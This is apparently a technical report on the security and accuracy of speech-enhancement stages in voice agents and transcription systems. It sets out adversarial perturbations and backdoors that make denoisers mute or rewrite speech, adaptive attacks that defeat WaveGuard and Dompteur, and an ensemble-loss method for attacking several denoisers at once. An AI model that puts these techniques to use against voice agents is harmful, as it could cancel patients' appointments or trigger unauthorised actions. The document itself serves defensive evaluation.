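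Other researchers have moved enhancement closer to the recogniser. *Joint Enhancement and Classification using Coupled Diffusion Models of Signals and Logits* (2026) uses Whisper's intermediate outputs to guide a diffusion enhancer. *Latent-Level Enhancement with Flow Matching for Robust Automatic Speech Recognition* (Yang and Chang, 2026) cleans up the recogniser's internal representation of the sound instead of the sound itself. Both methods lower WER, but both still add a neural network that an attacker could target.

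The strongest reason to keep the enhancement stage is competing speech. If a television interview is playing behind a patient at a clinic, a recogniser that copes well with noise will transcribe the interview accurately, which the clinic does not want. Zolkepli (2026), in *The Voice on the Line*, tested voice isolation on nine sets of recordings, nearly all with other people talking. The average error rate was 46.8% without processing, 38.8% with a model that mostly removed noise, and 14.8% with Zolkepli's own isolator. Separation also helps when the system must transcribe every speaker. *Sommelier* (2026) tested it on two equally loud people who talked over each other the whole time, and it cut the word error rate for the second speaker from 44.4% to 13.8%.

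Isolation has a drawback when there is no other voice to remove. On clean calls with one speaker, Zolkepli's isolator changed 5.6% of the words in the recogniser's transcript.

### Agents that stop talking by mistake

Noise that sets off a voice agent's speech detector can make the agent break off mid-sentence, however good the transcript is.

Deepgram's *Audio Preprocessing & Barge-In* recommends skipping noise suppression for transcription, because it can clip quiet speakers, first words and short answers such as "yes" and "no". For voice agents, it advises starting without suppression and adding a tool such as Krisp if noise keeps interrupting the agent. For agents on the telephone, it calls suppression "usually unnecessary".

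The advice comes with no measurements, and the companies involved have products to sell. Deepgram sells speech recognition and benefits if customers believe its models don't need enhancement. Krisp sells noise suppression, and LiveKit charges extra for voice isolation. On LiveKit's one sample clip, isolation lowered the WER of Deepgram's Nova 3 from 117.6% to between 7.1% and 23.5%, depending on the isolation model. Even a recogniser that handles noise well can therefore need isolation when other people are speaking.

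Zolkepli used the audio from 816 simulated calls to LiveKit agents to measure interruptions. The calls had babble, street and household sounds, music or another voice in the background.

| Filter | False interruptions per minute of agent speech | Caller's turns missed | Whisper's WER on the caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.77 | 0.4% | 7.4% |
| GTCRN (noise suppression) | 5.33 | 0.1% | 11.0% |
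| VoxLock (voice isolation) | 1.18 | 6.8% | 17.0% |
| Zolkepli's isolator | 1.05 | 0.7% | 13.4% |
| Zolkepli's isolator, version for agents | 0.54 | 2.7% | 15.6% |

Ordinary noise suppression nearly doubled false interruptions, probably because the detector is more likely to classify a background voice as speech once the noise around it is removed. So the usual reason for adding suppression to an agent seems to apply only to voice isolation. The voice isolator for agents cut false interruptions by about 80% but doubled the errors in transcribing the caller. Zolkepli works for Scicom, the company that released these isolators, and the callers were simulated, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The higher error rates are more convincing because they count against the company's own product.

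Deepgram also suggests letting the agent stop speaking only when the recogniser has transcribed at least one word. This would remove one reason for having a filter, but it needs a fast recogniser. In Zolkepli's live tests, late transcripts of the caller's last words interrupted the agent more often than noise did.

### What removal does for security

None of these accuracy tests included an attacker. An attacker can still target the recogniser directly when there is no denoiser, and the hidden commands that Liu and colleagues sent through conferencing software did not depend on a weakness in a denoiser.

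Whether it is safer to leave the enhancement stage out depends on which models the attacker has. Removing it helps most if only the denoiser is public, but may do harm if only the recogniser is public. If both are public, removing it may make little difference, because the separately trained denoiser that Joshi and colleagues tested gave almost no protection.

Leaving out the denoiser also removes any backdoor in it that could mute a speaker. But an operator can remove only the stages it controls, not any denoising on the caller's laptop or phone. An application that records sound itself can request less processing. Deepgram's example code for web browsers, for instance, keeps echo cancellation on and turns noise suppression off.

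### A medical transcript

For transcribing clinical consultations, accuracy and security mostly favor leaving the enhancement stage out. The recordings by Chondhekar and colleagues are similar to this use, and denoising made every result worse. No voice agent is talking, so enhancement isn't needed to prevent false interruptions. Voice isolation would also be a poor fit, because a consultation has at least two speakers and the record needs all of them. A clinic should leave the stage out unless tests on its own recordings show a clear benefit, which is most likely somewhere very loud, such as an ambulance.

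### A home assistant

For a home assistant, the important number is how often it misunderstands a command. In *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse*, Fela and Mowlaee (2026) ran 2,974 spoken commands through Whisper and a language model that chose the user's intent from a list of 77. Moderate noise changed the chosen intent for 13.5% of commands. Denoising the noisy recordings with MetricGAN+ raised this to 31.8%; for example, "Book me a train ticket" became "We're free to go."

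Some of those changes might have been corrections, since Whisper got about half the words wrong even on the clean recordings. Fela and Mowlaee checked the changes against the true intents. With MetricGAN+, 18.9% of commands went from right to wrong and 2.5% from wrong to right. With noise alone, the figures were 6.0% and 1.8%.

A home assistant needs echo cancellation, because its own loudspeaker can drown out the user, but it probably doesn't need this kind of noise suppression. When the echo was at least as loud as the user, the intent changed for 83.6% of commands, mostly because Whisper transcribed the loudspeaker's audio. A neural echo canceller reduced this to 40.4%. Attackers could also target a neural canceller, although none of the published attacks on enhancement described here was tested on one. If a television often sets off the assistant, voice isolation may be worth testing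 too.

### A telephone agent

This is the hardest case, because the filter that stops false interruptions also damages the caller's words. Narrowband phone lines make the damage worse. Zolkepli rebuilt six noisy phone calls and counted how many of the caller's words Parakeet transcribed correctly. The count was 220 without an isolator and 120 with an early version of the agent isolator that runs on a CPU. Removing high-frequency noise before the isolator raised the count to 170.

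A developer could send the filtered sound to the speech detector and the raw sound to the recogniser. An attack on the filter could then make the agent miss the patient's turn or stop talking, but it could not change "Friday" to "Monday" in the transcript by altering the filter's output. But the transcript would include speech from the television, and the language model would have to work out which words were the patient's. Zolkepli did not test this arrangement. If a clinic's patients mostly call from quiet rooms, it is probably better to start without a filter.

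## What other defences exist, and how well do they work?

A clinic whose patients often call with a television on may keep voice isolation despite the risks, and then needs ways to make attacks harder or limit the damage. The most effective defence tested on a cascade so far is to train the denoiser against attacks on both models together, but this requires model weights that most developers don't have. The table lists the alternatives.

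| Measure | How far researchers have tested it | Did the attacker plan for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random noise | On enhancement | No |
| Combining or switching denoisers | Only proposed | – |
| Comparing transcripts before and after a fixed transformation | Only on recognisers | Yes |
| Comparing transcripts of raw and enhanced sound | Only proposed | – |
| Removing inaudible sound | Only on recognisers | Yes |
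| Confirmation, restricted permissions and fallbacks | Only proposed for attacks on enhancement, though standard advice for voice agents | – |

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on AI systems for the US standards agency NIST, which describes the taxonomy as voluntary guidance. Its categories include evasion, which covers adversarial perturbations, and poisoning, which covers backdoors such as Ouroboros. NIST released an earlier edition with a warning, reported by SecurityWeek, that no foolproof protection existed, and there is still none for speech enhancement.

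### Adding random noise

Schwarzer and colleagues added random noise to attacked recordings before denoising them. The noise disturbs the attacker's perturbation, and the denoiser should then remove most of the noise.

Adding noise 15 dB below the recording, or about 18% of its amplitude, largely smoothed out the perturbations, whether the attacker had kept them 8, 12 or 16 dB below the masking threshold. Noise as loud as the recording worked less well because it also covered the speech. The protection was only partial, as STOI, a measure of speech intelligibility, rose but did not return to its usual level. It also appeared only at noise levels that harmed normal performance.

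The attacker in this test did not know about the added noise. The defence would fail even against such an attacker in the toy denoiser described earlier. Noise 15 dB below the signal typically moves the toy's score by about 1.3, while the perturbation moves it by 8, so the mask usually stays below 0.1. Real denoisers respond less evenly, and a perturbation computed without noise may work only for a narrow range of inputs. Schwarzer and colleagues expect that an attacker who knows about the noise and can average gradients over many random samples of it would probably get around the defence.

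Reverberation may offer some protection too. In the simulated room, loosening the attacker's masking limit barely strengthened the attack. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that a room's echoes might smooth out perturbations, even ones computed for that room, but they also say the cause could be their search method. An operator could add artificial echoes, but this would probably make the recogniser less accurate.

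### Using more than one denoiser

Perturbations computed for one denoiser had almost no effect on the others, so Schwarzer and colleagues propose running several denoisers together or switching between them at random. They did not test either idea.

Suppose an operator averages the outputs of four denoisers, and an attack makes one of them produce gibberish. If the other three outputs line up and all four are equally loud, the speech has three times the amplitude of the gibberish, a difference of about 9.5 dB. Many recognisers would cope with that much interference. Real outputs would line up less well, partly because Demucs removes reverberation and the other three models keep it.

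Random switching takes less computation because only one denoiser runs at a time. With four equally likely denoisers, an attack on one of them would work a quarter of the time. But an attacker who can try five times would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once.

A better-prepared attacker would compute one perturbation for all four denoisers by minimizing the average of their losses:

L(δ) = ¼ · (L₁(δ) + L₂(δ) + L₃(δ) + L₄(δ))

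The computation required would not stop this attacker. In one hour, Schwarzer and colleagues ran 20,000 search steps on either Demucs or Full-SubNet+, 10,000 on MP-SENet, or 5,000 on FRCRN. At those speeds, running 5,000 steps on all four models would take about two hours. Full-SubNet+'s exploding gradients could outweigh the gradients from the other three, but the attacker could scale each model's gradient separately before averaging.

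It is unknown whether a single hidden perturbation can defeat all four models. Weak transfer is encouraging, but it only shows that a perturbation computed for one model rarely works on another by accident, so one that works on all four could still exist. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) made a similar criticism in *Dompteur* of an earlier defence that compared the transcripts of several recognisers. That defence's security depended on attacks not transferring, but research on images had already shown that attacks can transfer.

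Using several models also helps against a backdoor only if the models have different origins. Zhou and colleagues planted the Ouroboros backdoor in four different denoiser designs by poisoning the same training data, so four denoisers trained on one corrupted dataset could all output silence at the same time.

### Comparing two transcripts

Another approach is to detect attacks instead of resisting them. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, transcribed each recording twice, once as it arrived and once after a transformation that changes the sound slightly. Ordinary speech should give nearly the same text both times, while a finely tuned perturbation may stop working. If x is the recording, T the transformation and f the recogniser, WaveGuard raises an alarm when

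CER(f(x), f(T(x))) > t

The character error rate (CER) is the number of character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer transcript. The operator chooses the threshold t.

The researchers tested five transformations on 100 ordinary recordings and attacked versions of them. Detection accuracy was 95% to 100% against targeted attacks not designed to evade the defence, and 83% to 92% against an untargeted universal perturbation. Untargeted attacks are harder to detect because they distort the original words instead of replacing them with a very different sentence, so the transcripts before and after transformation differ less.

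Hussain and colleagues then built an adaptive attack designed to make both transcripts match the attacker's sentence. The table shows three of the transformations. Half of the recordings were attacked, so 50% accuracy is no better than guessing.

| Transformation | Peak of perturbation relative to peak of speech | Raw transcript matched the attacker's sentence | Transformed transcript matched it | Detection accuracy |
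|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −45.3 dB | 100% | – | – |
| Filtering | −44.1 dB | 91% | 72% | 50% |
| Lower sampling rate | −32.7 dB | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Mel reconstruction | −29.4 dB | 34% | 0% | 95.5% |
| Mel reconstruction | −23.5 dB | 53% | 0% | 84% |
| Mel reconstruction | −15.1 dB | 100% | 31% | 50% |

Filtering turned down the lowest and highest frequencies, as simple noise removal often does, and the attacker defeated it with almost no extra noise. Mel reconstruction was a much stronger defence. It condenses the sound into 80 frequency bands without phase, much as feature extraction does, and builds a new waveform from them. To defeat it, the attacker had to make the perturbation about 30 dB louder, which made it clearly audible.

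The 95.5% figure is less impressive than it looks, because two-thirds of those attacks had failed to produce the attacker's exact sentence even before the transformation. Hussain and colleagues also tested only targeted adaptive attacks, although untargeted attacks had been harder to detect.

### Comparing raw and enhanced sound

An operator with a denoiser already has a transformation in place, so it could transcribe both the raw and the enhanced sound and treat a disagreement as a warning. This requires a second run of the recogniser, which can happen at the same time as the first. Nobody appears to have tested this as a way to detect attacks on a denoiser, but the experiments described earlier suggest what would happen.

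| Attack | Transcript of raw sound | Transcript of enhanced sound | Would the comparison catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden noise makes the denoiser destroy speech | Mostly correct | Gibberish or empty | Probably |
| Perturbation makes the denoiser output a chosen sentence | Probably the user's words | Attacker's sentence | Probably |
| Backdoor mutes clean speech | Correct | Empty | Yes |
| Perturbation for the recogniser alone, which the denoiser removes | Wrong | Correct | Yes |
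| Perturbation for the recogniser alone, which survives denoising | Wrong | Wrong | Only if the errors differ |
| Perturbation computed for both paths | Attacker's sentence | Attacker's sentence | No |

The evidence is strongest for the first row, because Whisper transcribed the attacked recordings about as well as unattacked ones until a denoiser processed them. The second row is less certain, because Makarov and colleagues did not transcribe their attacked inputs.

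The last row shows the adaptive attack, which an attacker could compute with a two-part loss like the one Jayashankar and colleagues used. The attacker must also control the recogniser's output on the raw sound, so attacking the denoiser alone is no longer enough. This helps considerably if the recogniser is private, but much less if its weights are public.

False alarms are the main practical problem. Hussain and colleagues point out that legitimate commands vastly outnumber attacks, so a system that serves the public needs an extremely low false alarm rate. Denoisers change words too often to meet that requirement. Zolkepli's isolator changed 5.6% of the words in transcripts of clean calls. If those changes were independent, a quarter of five-word requests would contain at least one changed word (1 − 0.944⁵ = 0.25), and a clinic with 1,000 such requests a day would get about 250 false alarms.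 The true number would probably be lower because errors tend to cluster, but it would still be far too high.

A looser threshold would miss the attacks that matter most. "Cancel my appointment on Friday" and "Cancel my appointment on Monday" differ in three of 31 characters, a character error rate (CER) of about 10%. Changing "my appointment" to "the appointment" also takes three edits, but is harmless.

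Comparing the actions that the two transcripts would trigger makes more sense, since a changed "my" would then not matter, but ordinary enhancement errors would still cause many false alarms. By Fela and Mowlaee's figures, noise changed 13.5% of intents, and the share rose to 31.8% after denoising with MetricGAN+. The two paths therefore disagreed on at least 18.3% of the commands with no attacker involved, though a gentler denoiser would reduce this.

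A comparison of the transcripts from before and after voice isolation is hardest to use when there is background speech, which is what isolation is meant to remove. If a television is on, the raw transcript contains its words and the isolated one should not, so the two will nearly always differ, even without an attack.

A disagreement also doesn't show which transcript is right. If the system always used the transcript of the raw sound, an attacker with a copy of the recogniser could exploit this. Asking the caller to repeat the request is safer, although someone who only wants to disrupt the service could cause disagreements on purpose.

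### Removing what people cannot hear

Eisenhofer and colleagues accepted that attacks on recognisers would continue and tried to make them audible. Their system, Dompteur, removes sound below 200 hertz and above 7,000 hertz, where speech carries little information. It also sets every spectrogram bin below the masking threshold to zero. They trained the recogniser Kaldi from scratch on the filtered sound so that it would not depend on anything people cannot hear.

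The attacker knew the whole system, computed gradients through the filters, and could make the perturbation as loud as necessary. The attacker tried to make the system transcribe each of 50 recordings as "send secret financial report". The margin in the table is how many decibels the filter's cut-off was above the masking threshold, so a higher margin removes more sound.

| System | WER without attack | Successful attacks | Average SNR, recording relative to perturbation |
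|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, hidden perturbation | 5.90% | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 0 dB | 6.10% | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 6 dB | 6.45% | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 12 dB | 7.37% | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 14 dB | 7.83% | 0 of 50 | – |

Eisenhofer and colleagues report that Dompteur forced attackers to make perturbations 24.33 dB louder on average. That figure compares the first row with the 12 dB margin, where only two attacks succeeded. The 6 dB margin gives a more reliable estimate because 46 attacks succeeded there. At that margin, the perturbations were louder than the speech itself and about 13 dB louder than the hidden ones, or nearly five times the amplitude. In a listening test with 355 people recruited online, participants could easily tell attacked recordings from the originals.

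This result may not carry over to denoisers. The filter removes whole bins, so it leaves a perturbation in place wherever louder speech shares the bin. For example, if the masking threshold is 40 dB, a bin with speech at 60 dB and a perturbation at 28 dB passes through unchanged. If the speech were at 30 dB, the filter would remove both. The filter would therefore remove Schwarzer and colleagues' perturbations from some bins but not others, and nobody has tested whether what remains would be enough to destroy speech.

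Putting the filter in front of existing models can also make them less accurate. Ordinary Kaldi's word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74% on filtered recordings because it had learned to use sounds that people cannot hear. The denoiser and recogniser might both need retraining.

### Limiting what a wrong transcript can do

An operator can also assume that some transcripts will be wrong and restrict what the system can do in response. This requires no access to either model's weights, and it also helps against ordinary recognition errors.

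OpenAI advises developers of voice agents to match confirmation to the risk of the action. An agent can look up an order without asking, but it should confirm account changes. Before a purchase, payment or cancellation, it should state the amount, the target and the consequence. Suppose a patient asks to cancel her Friday appointment and the denoiser changes "Friday" to "Monday". She would say yes to "Shall I cancel your appointment?", but she could catch the error if the agent asked "Shall I cancel your appointment on Monday?" The attacker would then also have to turn her "no" into a "yes", which is harder because the timing and wording of her reply are hard to predict.

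Confirmation doesn't help if the attacker is the caller, or plays sounds to a home assistant while nobody is listening, because someone who can insert "unlock the door" can also insert "yes". Risky commands therefore need authentication that does not depend on the recogniser's output. According to OpenAI's *Realtime* reference documentation, the Realtime API can report key presses on phone calls as separate events. A clinic could ask for a PIN on the keypad before changing an appointment, and a perturbation aimed at speech should not affect the key presses.

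Developers usually set confirmation rules in the model's instructions, which the model may fail to follow. Checks in ordinary software are more dependable. When the model calls a function in the developer's own application, the application can require confirmation before acting and check whether the request makes sense. For example, if the model tries to cancel a patient's Monday appointment and the patient has none that day, the cancellation should fail and the agent should ask again.

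For tools on remote servers, OpenAI recommends giving the model only the tools it needs and requiring approval for any action that a developer "would not auto-run". One of its examples connects an agent to a calendar but lets it only search for and read events. An agent with these limits could pass the patient's request to a receptionist, but no perturbation could make it delete an appointment.

### When speech disappears

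OpenAI tells developers to have the agent ask the caller to repeat unclear speech instead of guessing, which is a sensible response to gibberish. For silence and background noise, it recommends that the agent say nothing and keep listening. This is reasonable on an ordinary call, but if an attack or a backdoor has muted the patient, the agent will never answer her.

Developers can set a timeout for this case. If the Realtime API detects no speech for that long, it adds the empty audio to the conversation and has the model respond, for example by asking whether the caller is still there. The timeout alone will not help if the caller's next sentence is also lost.

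A better fallback would run a second speech detector on the raw sound. If it finds speech where the enhanced sound has none, the system could turn off noise reduction or transfer the call to a person. The developer's application already has the audio it sent, and OpenAI lets developers retrieve the user's audio after noise cancellation, so the application could compare the two. Filtering and fine-tuning did not reliably remove Ouroboros, but this check should work particularly well against it because clean speech is the easiest kind to detect. Speech from a television would also set off the second detector, so the fallback suits ordinary noise suppression better than voice isolation.

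### Testing a cascade

Developers who test their own defence often attack it too weakly. One detector from 2019 compared the transcript of the first part of a recording with the same part of the full transcript. Its developers tried several adaptive attacks and concluded that it withstood them. Hussain and colleagues report that a later group fooled it every time with little added noise. WaveGuard and Dompteur have also been tested against adaptive attacks mainly by their own developers.

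An adaptive test should therefore give the attacker access to the denoiser, the recogniser and every check between them, and run the search until the results stop improving. If the defence is random, the attacker should average over the randomness. Testers should also raise the limit on the perturbation until the defence breaks, as Hussain and colleagues did. If an attack fails even with no limit, the search is usually at fault, because an attacker could replace the recording entirely. The tests should include untargeted attacks and changes to a single word, which are harder to detect than a new sentence.

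The test has to cover the full chain, including the codec, the speech detector and the agent's final action. Testers can't tell from a denoiser's STOI score whether the agent cancelled the wrong appointment. They should transcribe the sound before and after enhancement and compare each transcript with both the user's words and the attacker's, which makes four comparisons. Makarov and colleagues made only one of them.

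Tests without an attacker are just as necessary. They should include clean studio speech to expose a backdoor like Ouroboros. Ordinary calls, with and without other voices, would show how many word errors the defence causes and how often it raises a false alarm. The operator should repeat these tests whenever a supplier updates either model.

People also need to listen to the input, to judge whether the attack is hidden, and to the output, to judge whether the words survive. Schwarzer and colleagues' listening study is a good model. It included two pairs with obvious noise to check that participants were paying attention, and it never asked a participant to transcribe both the attacked and unattacked versions of the same clip. A test for approving a product would need many more clips, including some in which the attack failed.
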